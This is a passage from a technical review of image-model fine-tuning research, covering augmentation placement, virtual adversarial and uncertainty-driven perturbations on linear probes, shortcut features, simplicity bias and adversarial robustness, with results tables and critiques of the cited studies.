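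In the fine-tuning stage, AugMix and RandAugment roughly halved the calibration error of LP+FT and raised accuracy on corrupted images by eight or nine points. In the probe stage, AugMix lowered the AUROC for anomaly detection from 0.65 to 0.55, close to guessing. This result, from Trivedi and colleagues' own table, contradicts their statement that the two augmentations improved safety under every protocol. CutMix in the fine-tuning stage lowered the AUROC to 0.27, which means that the detector usually gave anomalies lower anomaly scores than ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

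Full fine-tuning's apparent lead in anomaly detection rests on an AUROC of 1.00, which also needs to be treated with caution. Perfect separation would be remarkable, because the anomalies include photographs of ordinary scenes and the model misclassifies more than 4% of familiar pictures. Full fine-tuning got this score with and without augmentation, and again in the 2023 follow-up, so it is not a misprint in one row. It could still come from some difference in how the code prepares familiar and anomalous images, but neither paper explains the score.

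### Soft labels as an explanation for the CutMix result

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the poor results of MixUp and CutMix to their mixed (soft) labels, claiming that cross-entropy loss with soft labels distorts the features. They did not test this claim, which would require using CutMix images with a single hard label, or ordinary images with soft labels, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the pasted patches.

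Two of their results count against the claim. CutMix lowered the linear probe's OOD accuracy by almost 13 points while the features were frozen, so the damage was in the head. Full fine-tuning from a random head used the same soft labels and reached 96.5% ID accuracy, the highest of any CutMix result, while losing less than two points of OOD accuracy. Soft labels alone therefore do not cause the drop to 79.4%.

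The collapse occurred only when CutMix followed an ordinary probe. It also lowered ID accuracy to about the level of a probe alone, so it looks more like a failure of training than a trade-off. A mismatch between the two stages might explain it. The probe was trained on unmixed images and may have become very confident, whereas CutMix penalises confidence. At a learning rate of only 0.00001, the head can hardly adjust, so most of the correction would have to come from changes to the features. Trivedi and colleagues used the same learning rates for every augmentation, so they did not test whether another rate would prevent the collapse.

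### Virtual adversarial training on the probe's features

None of these augmentations targets the model's weak points. Trivedi and colleagues proposed using a hardness-promoting method in the probe stage and the varied images only in fine-tuning. They expected the harder examples to produce a smoother head, one whose predictions change little when the features change slightly. They also expected such a head to be a better starting point for fine-tuning.

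The method they chose was virtual adversarial training (VAT). Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, describe it as a way to train a classifier to give stable predictions around each example. It measures the change in a prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an original prediction $p$ and a new one $q$, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

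If a small change moves a two-class prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$. The first term is 0.365 and the second is −0.139, so the divergence is about 0.23. It would be zero only if the prediction stayed the same.

Miyato and colleagues perturb the pixels of an image. Trivedi and colleagues instead perturb the features $h$ that the frozen network passes to the probe. For each training image, the procedure is as follows:

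1. Compute the features $h$ and the head's prediction $p(h)$.
2. Draw a random direction and move the features a tiny distance along it. Without this step the next one would fail, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has moved and its gradient there is zero.
3. Compute the gradient of the divergence at the new point. This gives a direction in which the prediction is especially sensitive.
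4. Rescale that gradient to a fixed length $\epsilon$, which gives the perturbation $r$.
5. Compute the divergence between $p(h)$ and $p(h+r)$, multiply it by a weight $\alpha$, add it to the ordinary loss and update the head.

The loss for an image of class $y$ is therefore

$$-\ln p_y(h) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(h)\,\|\,p(h+r)\big).$$

To get a more accurate direction, one can move the original features a tiny distance along the gradient from step 3, instead of a random direction, and compute the gradient again, but Miyato and colleagues found that a single round was enough. VAT takes up to three times the computation of ordinary training on a whole network, but it adds little computation on a probe because the gradients pass only through the head.

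A two-class head with invented numbers shows why the direction of the shift matters. Suppose the log-odds of the first class are $3h_1 + 4h_2$ and an image has features (0.2, 0.4). The log-odds are then 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.90. A shift of length 0.36 directly against the weights (3, 4) lowers the log-odds by 1.8 and the probability to 0.60, the same change as in the example above. A shift of the same length at right angles to the weights leaves the probability unchanged. Much of a random shift would be in directions that don't affect the prediction, while VAT applies the entire shift in a direction that does.

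The search finds the line along which the prediction is sensitive, but it doesn't determine which direction along that line changes the prediction more. In this example, the random start in step 2 would move the features the other way half the time, raising the probability to 0.98 with a divergence of only 0.09. VAT is therefore an approximate search for hard examples, and some of its perturbations make the prediction more confident.

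VAT also differs from adversarial training in that its search does not use the label. It looks for the largest change in the current prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. It therefore works on unlabelled data, the main use Miyato and colleagues intended. In the probe, the first term of the loss still corrects wrong predictions.

Miyato and colleagues checked that the direction matters by comparing VAT with perturbations of the same kind in random directions. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained from scratch on all the labels, the error was 6.67% without perturbations, 6.30% with random ones and 5.81% with VAT. With only 4,000 labels, the error was 18.6% with random perturbations and 14.9% with VAT.

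### VAT in the probe followed by augmented fine-tuning

The main results combine the two stages. The first four rows below differ only in whether the probe uses VAT and whether fine-tuning uses RandAugment.

| Protocol | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | AUROC for anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, then FT | 94.6% | 86.6% | 69.0% | 0.217 | 0.65 |
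| LP, then FT with RandAugment | 95.5% | 89.3% | 77.1% | 0.119 | 0.83 |
| LP with VAT, then FT | 96.1% | 89.1% | 74.4% | 0.165 | 0.87 |
| LP with VAT, then FT with RandAugment | 96.6% | 92.2% | 80.1% | 0.090 | 0.95 |
| LP with VAT, then FT with AugMix | 96.4% | 91.3% | 81.4% | 0.082 | 0.93 |
| FT with RandAugment | 96.3% | 87.1% | 78.7% | 0.082 | 1.00 |
| FT with AugMix | 96.1% | 86.3% | 81.4% | 0.089 | 1.00 |

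Using VAT in the linear probe improved all five measures, whether or not fine-tuning used RandAugment. The gains in OOD accuracy were nearly additive. VAT alone added about 2.5 points to LP+FT, RandAugment alone added 2.8, and the two together added 5.6. This suggests that they correct different weaknesses, since the combined gain should have been smaller if they corrected the same one.

Compared with full fine-tuning on RandAugment images, the combined protocol gained 5.1 points of OOD accuracy, 1.4 points on corrupted images and 0.3 points of ID accuracy. Its calibration error was slightly higher, at 0.090 against 0.082, and its AUROC was 0.95 against the doubtful 1.00. Trivedi and colleagues overstate the result when they describe an improvement on all metrics over the best augmented protocols. Elsewhere they write more accurately that the method begins to close the gap with full fine-tuning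 on safety. The tables don't show variation between seeds, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise, but the gain in OOD accuracy is large.

How impressive 92.2% is depends on the baseline. Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL.

| Protocol | OOD accuracy, Kumar and colleagues | OOD accuracy, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| LP | 85.1% | 81.9% |
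| FT | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| LP+FT | 90.7% | 86.6% |

Kumar and colleagues' LP+FT model was four points more accurate than the 2022 study's, and it also beat that study's LP+FT with RandAugment in fine-tuning. They tried six learning rates for LP+FT and picked the best on ID validation data. They also trained the probe differently, as a regularised logistic regression. The full VAT protocol exceeds their result by only 1.5 points, a gap that different training settings could explain. Better tuning might therefore have produced some of the accuracy that the 2022 study gained from augmentation. The study also used only one pretrained network and one shifted dataset, so even a reliable gain on STL might not carry over to other shifts.

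The hypothesis about stages remains only partly tested. With VAT in the probe stage followed by plain fine-tuning, accuracy on STL was 89.1%, compared with 87.9% for RandAugment, 87.5% for CutMix and 86.6% for AugMix. But VAT alters features and the others alter pixels, so the methods differ in more than hardness. Random noise on the features would have been a better control, as in the experiments by Miyato and colleagues. The study also did not test RandAugment in both stages, which might have matched the proposed combination, or VAT in the fine-tuning stage. The 2023 follow-up tested VAT in the fine-tuning stage on synthetic images, where it worked less well than in the probe stage.

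### Later uses of augmentation by stage

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison of placements, though some later work adopts one of them. *D-GAP* (2025) trains a linear probe first and adds its augmentation only during full fine-tuning. The augmentation alters both the pixels and the spatial frequencies of an image. *D-GAP* follows this order on four real-world datasets, including iWildCam and Camelyon17, but skips the probe on PACS, OfficeHome and Digits-DG to match earlier studies. The order agrees with the RandAugment results above, but *D-GAP* applies it as established practice and does not compare it with augmenting the probe.

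*Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few Shot Image Classification* (2024) tests augmentation at the probe stage by augmenting the frozen features while training a new head. This beat an ordinary linear probe by more than two points with one labelled image per class, and by at least three with 5 to 25. Part of that lead comes from a more elaborate head. Compared with the same kind of head trained without augmentation, the gain was 5.4 points with one image per class but only 0.9 with 25. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if the trend continues, feature augmentation would add little to a CIFAR-10 probe's accuracy. The benefit of VAT would then have to come mainly from its effect on later fine-tuning.

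## Hard perturbations against shortcut features: one synthetic and three real datasets

In the 2022 experiment, a linear probe trained with VAT led to a better fine-tuned model, but the results did not show why. To explain this, Trivedi and colleagues argued in their 2023 follow-up that limiting feature distortion is not enough, because fine-tuning can also suffer from simplicity bias, a reliance on simple but unreliable features. A probe trained on hard perturbations might depend less on these features, and so might the model fine-tuned from it.

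### Pictures paired with digits

It is hard to tell which feature a model uses in ordinary photographs, so Trivedi and colleagues built images with a known shortcut. Each image joins a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit from MNIST. Each class has its own digit, such as 2 for birds. The label is always the class of the CIFAR-10 picture, and the digit matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

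The test images use STL pictures instead. In one version, the digits still match the classes. In the other, the digits are random and match the class only 10% of the time, which is the accuracy a model would get by using the digit alone. Each cell below gives accuracy on the matched version, then on the random one. All the models except those in the last row started from the ResNet-50 used in 2022.

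| Protocol | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 91.6% / 79.1% | 93.9% / 78.6% | 95.1% / 77.0% |
| FT | 98.1% / 60.2% | 99.3% / 36.3% | 97.9% / 27.0% |
| LP+FT | 97.9% / 84.2% | 94.8% / 78.1% | 95.9% / 75.5% |
| FT from random weights | 91.2% / 18.2% | 96.0% / 12.0% | 94.4% / 10.6% |

Full fine-tuning looks best when the digits are reliable but does far worse than the other two pretrained protocols when they are not. Its reliance on the digit can be roughly estimated if we assume that a model followed the digit on some images and classified the rest as accurately as the fully fine-tuned model classified plain STL pictures (85.5%). A score of 60.2% would then mean it followed the digit on about a third of the images, and 27.0% would mean more than three quarters. Pretraining still helped, since the network trained from random weights scored close to 10%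 by the time the match reached 99%.

The result for full fine-tuning at a 99% match is uncertain because Trivedi and colleagues report 36.3% in their main table but 55.2% in a chart. With either figure, full fine-tuning is more than 20 points behind LP+FT.

In the 100% condition, every digit matches the class, and nothing in the training data indicates that the picture determines the class and the digit does not. A network that reads digits fits the data perfectly, so the test measures which of two equally valid rules the network adopts. The 95% condition is closer to a real shortcut because the digit does not match the class in one training image in twenty.

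### How a probe can misdirect fine-tuning

Trivedi and colleagues recommend fixing the shortcut during the probe because of the way gradients reach the features. Suppose the head computes a score

$$s = w_d h_d + w_p h_p$$

from a digit feature $h_d$ and a picture feature $h_p$. The gradient of the loss for the picture feature is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,w_p ,$$

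so if the head gives the picture little weight, fine-tuning receives little signal to improve the picture feature.

In a two-class task with invented weights of $w_d = 4$ and $w_p = 0.2$, an image on which both features equal 1 and point to the correct class has a score of 4.2, which gives that class a probability of 0.985. The error is only 0.015, so neither feature changes much. If the digit is wrong, with $h_d = -1$, the probability falls to 0.02 and the error rises to 0.98. The gradient is then 3.9 for the digit feature and 0.2 for the picture feature, so even on an image that exposes the shortcut, most of the update changes how the network computes the digit feature.

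Fine-tuning also updates the head, and the gradient for $w_p$ does not shrink when $w_p$ is small. Images with misleading digits can therefore restore weight to the picture over time. At a 100% match, no images have misleading digits, and the training error soon falls almost to zero.

This fits the pattern for LP+FT, which improved on the probe by five points at a 95% match but fell slightly below it at 99% and 100%. However, the probes in the experiment did not rely on the digit alone. Even at a 100% match, the probe scored 77.0% with random digits, probably because the frozen features came from photographs and represented objects well. The argument therefore describes an extreme case that the experiment did not produce. The severe failures occurred when full fine-tuning started from a new head instead of a probe and could reshape the features around the digit.

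### Three ways to change the probe

Trivedi and colleagues tried three modified probes, each followed by ordinary fine-tuning. One used VAT on the features, as in 2022. The 2023 paper prints the VAT loss with a minus sign before the divergence, which would train the head to change its predictions as much as possible under perturbation. The stated aim is to minimise the divergence, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

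The second probe used uncertainty-driven perturbations (UDP), a method from Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*. UDP looks for the shift $\delta$ of the features $h$ that makes the prediction least certain, as measured by its entropy $H$:

$$\delta_u = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} H(h+\delta).$$

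The search works like PGD, with entropy in place of the loss, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the shift. Training then uses the shifted features with the original label.

UDP stops at the decision boundary, where entropy is highest, while an attack on the loss can cross it. In the VAT example, the two-class head has log-odds of $3h_1 + 4h_2$, and an image at (0.2, 0.4) has a probability of 0.90 for the correct class and lies 0.44 from the boundary. If the limit is 1, an attack on the loss moves the image the full distance and reduces this probability to 0.06, whereas UDP stops at 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that UDP therefore permits larger limits, because an attack that goes too far produces examples that belong to the other class but keep the old label.

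Because of the same property, UDP makes examples easier when the model gets them confidently wrong. If the correct class has a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91. The most uncertain point is again the boundary, where the loss is only 0.69.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested UDP on networks trained from scratch. Their experiment closest to a perturbed probe used 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and perturbed the features, but it also trained the feature extractor. Accuracy was 48.2% without perturbations, 37.3% with perturbations that maximise the loss and 52.5% with UDP. In another experiment, they trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 and perturbed the images instead. They then froze the networks and trained new classifiers on their features for CIFAR-100. Accuracy was about 45% with features from UDP, 42.5% with those from ordinary training and at most 43.3% with those from the other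 adversarial methods. They interpret the improvement as a sign of weaker simplicity bias, but features can transfer better for other reasons too.

For the third method, Trivedi and colleagues trained 5, 10 or 20 sparse linear probes together by minimising their average loss, then averaged their weights to form one head. They hoped that the probes would rely on different features, so that no single shortcut would dominate the average. They call all three methods hardness-promoting, but averaging does not make any training example harder, so it is a useful comparison with the two methods that do.

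### Results on the paired images

Each modified probe made the fine-tuned model less dependent on the digit. The table gives accuracy on STL pictures with random digits.

| Probe before fine-tuning | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| VAT | 86.1% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| UDP | 86.0% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
| Averaged sparse probes | 86.7% | 82.9% | 82.4% |

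The gains from VAT were between 0.6 and 1.9 points, less than the minimum of 2 points that Trivedi and colleagues claim for all the methods. At a 100% match, fine-tuning after a VAT probe did slightly worse than an ordinary probe with no fine-tuning (77.0%). Averaging was the only method without hard examples. It spreads the decision over several features instead of perturbing them, and in this test it gave the largest gain at every level.

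At a 99% match in training, all three methods lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with matching digits. Accuracy was 98.4% after an ordinary probe, 97.6% after UDP, 97.2% after VAT and 96.6% after averaging. Averaging lost the most, although it gave the best results with random digits. At a 95% match there was no loss, with accuracy at 99.1% after all three modified probes and 99.0% after the ordinary probe.

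Trivedi and colleagues also moved the perturbations to the fine-tuning stage. UDP scored 83.6%, 77.8% and 74.2% at the three levels, slightly below LP+FT without perturbations. VAT scored 85.1%, 78.4% and 75.1%, about a point lower than when they used it in the probe. They conclude that fine-tuning may be too late to introduce perturbations. They did not try either method in both stages.

Earlier experiments on networks trained from scratch suggest why hard perturbations may not remove a shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used synthetic data in which some input coordinates separate the classes more simply than others. Adversarially trained networks still relied only on the simple coordinates when the attack was too small to overcome them. When the attack was large enough, training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing.

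*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) disputes this for joined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. It found that adversarial training removes the reliance on digits if the attack can change only the digit half of the image, because the digit then becomes unreliable while the picture stays intact. But limiting the attack this way requires knowing where the shortcut is. VAT and UDP don't use that information. They shift the features in whichever direction most affects the prediction, and that direction may involve the picture as well as the digit.

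### Results on three real datasets

Trivedi and colleagues then tested the modified probes on Living17, DomainNet and CIFAR-10. For DomainNet they used CLIP's ResNet-50, again with sketches as the fine-tuning data. For the other two datasets they used the same ResNet-50 as before. They fully fine-tuned every model after the probe. OOD accuracy for CIFAR-10 is the average of the accuracies on STL and CIFAR-10.1, and the table shows calibration error on clean ID images.

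| Dataset and probe | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Calibration error | AUROC for anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17, ordinary | 96.4% | 82.6% | 74.3% | 0.022 | 0.99 |
| Living17, UDP | 96.4% | 82.7% | 74.5% | 0.023 | 0.99 |
| Living17, VAT | 96.5% | 82.5% | 74.3% | 0.027 | 0.99 |
| Living17, averaged | 96.1% | 81.6% | 74.6% | 0.024 | 0.99 |
| DomainNet, ordinary | 89.9% | 79.9% | 63.4% | 0.043 | 0.90 |
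| DomainNet, UDP | 90.3% | 79.7% | 64.1% | 0.056 | 0.89 |
| DomainNet, VAT | 90.5% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 0.031 | 0.92 |
| DomainNet, averaged | 90.5% | 80.1% | 63.9% | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.4% | 86.8% | 69.2% | 0.048 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, UDP | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 0.033 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, VAT | 96.1% | 89.0% | 74.4% | 0.071 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, averaged | 94.7% | 88.9% | 70.3% | 0.032 | 0.93 |

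The modified probes made little difference on Living17, though averaging lowered OOD accuracy by a point. On DomainNet, VAT added 0.6 points of ID accuracy and 1.3 points on corrupted sketches, but only 0.2 points of OOD accuracy. The clear gains were on CIFAR-10, where all three methods raised OOD accuracy by about two points and anomaly detection by much more. The modified probes also beat full fine-tuning without a probe, which reached 87.5% OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

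VAT gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10. It raised calibration error on clean images from 0.048 to 0.071 but lowered it on corrupted images from 0.215 to 0.165. UDP and averaging improved calibration on both kinds of image, so a developer who needs reliable confidence estimates might accept their slightly lower accuracy.

None of the methods protected the CIFAR-10 models against attack. Under a 10-step PGD attack with a small budget, accuracy was 0.2% after an ordinary probe, at most 0.3% after a modified one, and only 2.3% after full fine-tuning.

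VAT probably made no difference to calibration on DomainNet's OOD images, though the reported results conflict. The calibration error after a VAT probe is 0.20. The main results table lists 0.11 after an ordinary probe, which would make VAT much worse, but an appendix table lists 0.20 for the same model. The appendix is probably right, because the main table seems to have values in the wrong columns.

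Trivedi and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a larger ResNet-101, pretrained with another contrastive method, SimCLR. LP+FT had 93.9% OOD accuracy. The best modified probe raised this to only 94.2%, and some settings lowered it. The table for this test has its own labelling problem, as it lists a feature similarity of less than 0.3 for linear probes, although their features never changed and should score 1.

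### How far the features moved

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how much the features must change to suit the task. They measure this change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of features match apart from rotation and scale.

| Dataset | CKA after FT | CKA after LP+FT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| DomainNet | 0.61 | 0.92 |
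| Living17 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Living17 is a subset of ImageNet, the pretraining dataset, so the pretrained features needed hardly any change and ordinary LP+FT was already hard to beat. The features needed more change for CIFAR-10. On this account, a better probe helps most when fine-tuning has to change the features substantially, because it steers those changes away from shortcuts.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning changed the features by almost the same amount with and without a modified probe, with CKA between 0.776 and 0.785. Trivedi and colleagues infer that the gains did not come from reducing feature distortion alone. The inference is reasonable, although two models can be equally far from the pretrained one and differ in which features changed. The result also does not show that a weaker simplicity bias caused the gains, since nobody had measured reliance on shortcuts in the real datasets.

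CKA also measures how far the features moved, not how far they needed to, and it depends on the training settings. On DomainNet, the learning rate was 0.0003 for full fine-tuning and 0.0000003 for LP+FT, a thousand times lower. Trivedi and colleagues say that such small rates were necessary for acceptable results, which supports their view that the features need little change for DomainNet. But the low rate also partly explains the high CKA for LP+FT. With only three datasets and two kinds of pretraining, many other differences could explain the pattern equally well.

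The DomainNet results for full fine-tuning only partly fit the shortcut explanation. The model had high training accuracy but reached just 76.1% on new sketches and 45.2% on OOD images, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts. They also hold that simplicity bias makes models vulnerable to attack, but full fine-tuning was the most resistant of the three protocols, with 41.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 19.3% for LP+FT.

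### Stronger perturbations and added augmentation

If harder examples produced the gain on CIFAR-10, the gain should depend on the strength of the perturbation. An appendix table reports results for UDP limits that span a factor of 20. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

| UDP limit $\epsilon$ | Probe alone | After fine-tuning | AUROC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No UDP | 91.4% / 81.9% | 94.4% / 86.8% | 0.65 |
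| 0.005 | 91.3% / 83.3% | 94.6% / 88.6% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 90.3% / 83.6% | 94.5% / 88.7% | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 88.9% / 82.8% | 94.4% / 88.5% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 85.7% / 80.1% | 94.4% / 88.4% | 0.97 |

Increasing the limit from 0.005 to 0.1 lowered the probe's ID accuracy from 91.3% to 85.7%, but after fine-tuning the difference was only 0.2 points. OOD accuracy hardly varied either. The weakest UDP gave nearly the whole benefit, and harder examples improved only anomaly detection. A developer who judged the probes by their own accuracy would have rejected the one with the highest limit, even though it led to almost the same final model.

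The other appendix result is that the OOD gains from VAT in the probe and RandAugment in fine-tuning were nearly additive in the 2022 experiment on CIFAR-10, but not on DomainNet.

| Protocol on DomainNet | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted sketches | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, then FT | 89.9% | 79.9% | 63.4% | 19.3% |
| LP with VAT, then FT | 90.5% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 19.4% |
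| LP, then FT with RandAugment | 90.5% | 81.0% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| LP with VAT, then FT with RandAugment | 90.1% | 80.6% | 66.5% | 26.2% |

Adding VAT to the RandAugment protocol lowered ID accuracy, OOD accuracy and accuracy on corrupted sketches by about half a point each, and accuracy on corrupted photographs from 61.5% to 58.9%. Only accuracy under attack improved. VAT also lowered ID and OOD accuracy when added to AugMix. The large combined gain of 2022 therefore did not carry over to a second dataset, DomainNet, where a varied augmentation alone was the better choice.

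### Evidence that stronger simplicity bias can help

Trivedi and colleagues treat simplicity bias as something fine-tuning should reduce. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found that increasing it often improved fine-tuned CLIP models on both ID and OOD data, but they used the term for a different quantity from the one Trivedi and colleagues measured.

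For Chang and colleagues, a model has a strong simplicity bias if it responds much more to gradual changes across an image than to fine detail. They separate images into bands of spatial frequency, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Taking two images of different classes, they gradually replace one band of the first image with the same band of the second and leave its other bands alone. They add up the changes in the class score along the way and divide by the distance between the two bands. This gives a sensitivity for each band, and the measure of simplicity bias is

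$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}}} .$$

A higher ratio means a stronger bias. To increase it in ResNets, Chang and colleagues replaced the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother version. In a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), they scaled down the normalisation layers' weights. They then fine-tuned each whole image encoder on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.2 is another recreated test set. The attack is PGD with a limit of 0.03, about 8/255.

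| Model | Ratio | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50, stronger bias | 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 96.9% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101, stronger bias | 0.85 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.7% | 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 3.18 | 98.1% | 93.9% | 89.1% | 21.7% |
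| ViT-B/16, stronger bias | 3.31 | 98.0% | 94.7% | 89.3% | 17.3% |

The settings shown had the best average over the three test sets, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The gains were largest for ResNet-50, at 0.7 points ID and 1 to 2 points OOD. The same models lost 15 points under attack. Most other gradient-based attacks gave similar results.

The best amount of bias also depended on the task. On iWildCam's wildlife pictures, moderately increasing the bias raised ResNet-101's OOD score from 27.5 to 30.9. At the same setting, ResNet-50 gained 3.7 points ID but lost 0.4 points OOD. The transformer, which already had the highest ratio, did best on average with a weaker bias. Chang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's tiny pictures carry most of their information in low frequencies, while iWildCam requires more attention to detail.

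Trivedi and colleagues, by contrast, ask which feature a model relies on when two features predict the label. They measure accuracy after one of those features stops being reliable. A frequency ratio can't be used to identify the feature, because an MNIST digit has both a broad shape and sharp edges, so a model that uses only the digit could have a high or a low ratio.

The same feature can count as simple under one definition and complex under the other. Trivedi and colleagues list texture among the simple features that networks prefer, but fine texture consists largely of high frequencies, which Chang and colleagues associate with complex functions. A smoother model might therefore ignore a misleading texture, which would strengthen its simplicity bias by the 2025 definition and weaken it by the 2023 one. VAT could have a similar effect because it trains the head to respond less to small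 changes, though neither study measured this.

The results are therefore compatible, because low sensitivity to fine detail can help on CIFAR-10 even though relying on an unreliable digit hurts. However, they conflict with advice to reduce simplicity bias without specifying which kind. A direct test would fine-tune the smoother CLIP models on the paired images and then break the pairing, but Chang and colleagues used no dataset with a controlled shortcut.

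## Adversarial examples and the fine-tuning of image models

Perturbing a probe's features gave Trivedi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models no protection against attacks on the pixels. The usual defense is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Judging its benefits and drawbacks requires knowing how resistant a model is after ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured this resistance from the first few updates onward.

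### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

Li and colleagues started from ViT-Base, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods on six datasets. The methods were full fine-tuning, linear probing, LoRA, BitFit, adapters, Compacter and (IA)³. Compacter is an adapter with fewer parameters that builds its weight matrices from smaller ones, and (IA)³ trains only factors that rescale activations inside the network. None of the models was trained on adversarial images.

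On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, four of the methods (BitFit, LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning) reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack peaked near 25% at about step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Li and colleagues suggest that early training mainly fits the new, random parameters to the task, which improves both measures, and that later training picks up features that predict the class well but become unreliable when the image changes slightly. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not measure which features the models used.

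Gaining the last few points of accuracy reduced robustness more on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack stayed fairly stable as clean accuracy rose by its final two points. On Caltech-256 and two fine-grained datasets, CUB-200 (bird species) and Stanford Dogs (breeds), accuracy under attack dropped sharply over roughly the last ten points. The table gives the area under each method's Pareto frontier, where higher is better.

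| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

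BitFit gave the best balance on the two simple datasets, and Compacter on the three complex ones. Li and colleagues conclude that simple tasks suit changes at the edge of the network and complex tasks suit changes in or around its attention layers. The results on the simple datasets support this conclusion better than those on the complex ones. Compacter beat BitFit by only 0.01 on each complex dataset, while LoRA and adapters, which also work around the attention layers, did worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech-256. BitFit is also an odd example of a change at the edge, because it trains bias terms throughout the network. BitFit would be the best single choice for all five tasks.

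The published text swaps two pairs of numbers. Compacter's lead over the average method is 24% on Caltech-256 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs, and BitFit's lead is 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100. The reported peak of 25% on Caltech-256 also cannot be exact. The area under a frontier cannot exceed the highest accuracy under attack, so BitFit's area of 0.33 implies a peak of at least 33%.

OOD accuracy behaved differently when Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one of DomainNet's six styles and tested them on the others. It rose with ID accuracy, levelled off at a lower value and declined slightly when ID accuracy did, so the two did not trade off. This is compatible with the fall in effective robustness that Andreassen and colleagues found, because OOD accuracy can rise and still be lower than expected from ID accuracy.

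Li and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Kumar and colleagues, whose linear probe beat full fine-tuning on DomainNet by 24 points. Li and colleagues found that linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy (61% on average) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). They report each model's peak during training, which hides any later decline, but early stopping did not make full fine-tuning competitive in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. The pretrained models also differed. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts an advantage for probing only when the pretrained features already suit the task, and ImageNet-21K features may not suit drawings well enough.

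### An error in the linear argument

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the differences between methods, using Tsipras and colleagues' model of strong and weak features. Their pretrained classifier gives no weight to the strong feature and a weight of $1/d$ to each of $d$ weak features, which have mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Fine-tuning increases $k$ of these weights by $1/d$ each. They then ask how large $\eta$ must be for the classifier to be 99% accurate.

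The score, multiplied by the label, has a mean of $(d+k)\eta/d$. For 99% accuracy this mean must be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero. Li and colleagues put the variance at $(d+k)/d^2$, which gives

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{d+k}} .$$

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so $k = d$ and the bound drops to $2.33/\sqrt{2d}$. They infer that full fine-tuning can reach high accuracy by combining many features that are each less predictive, and that this makes the model more vulnerable.

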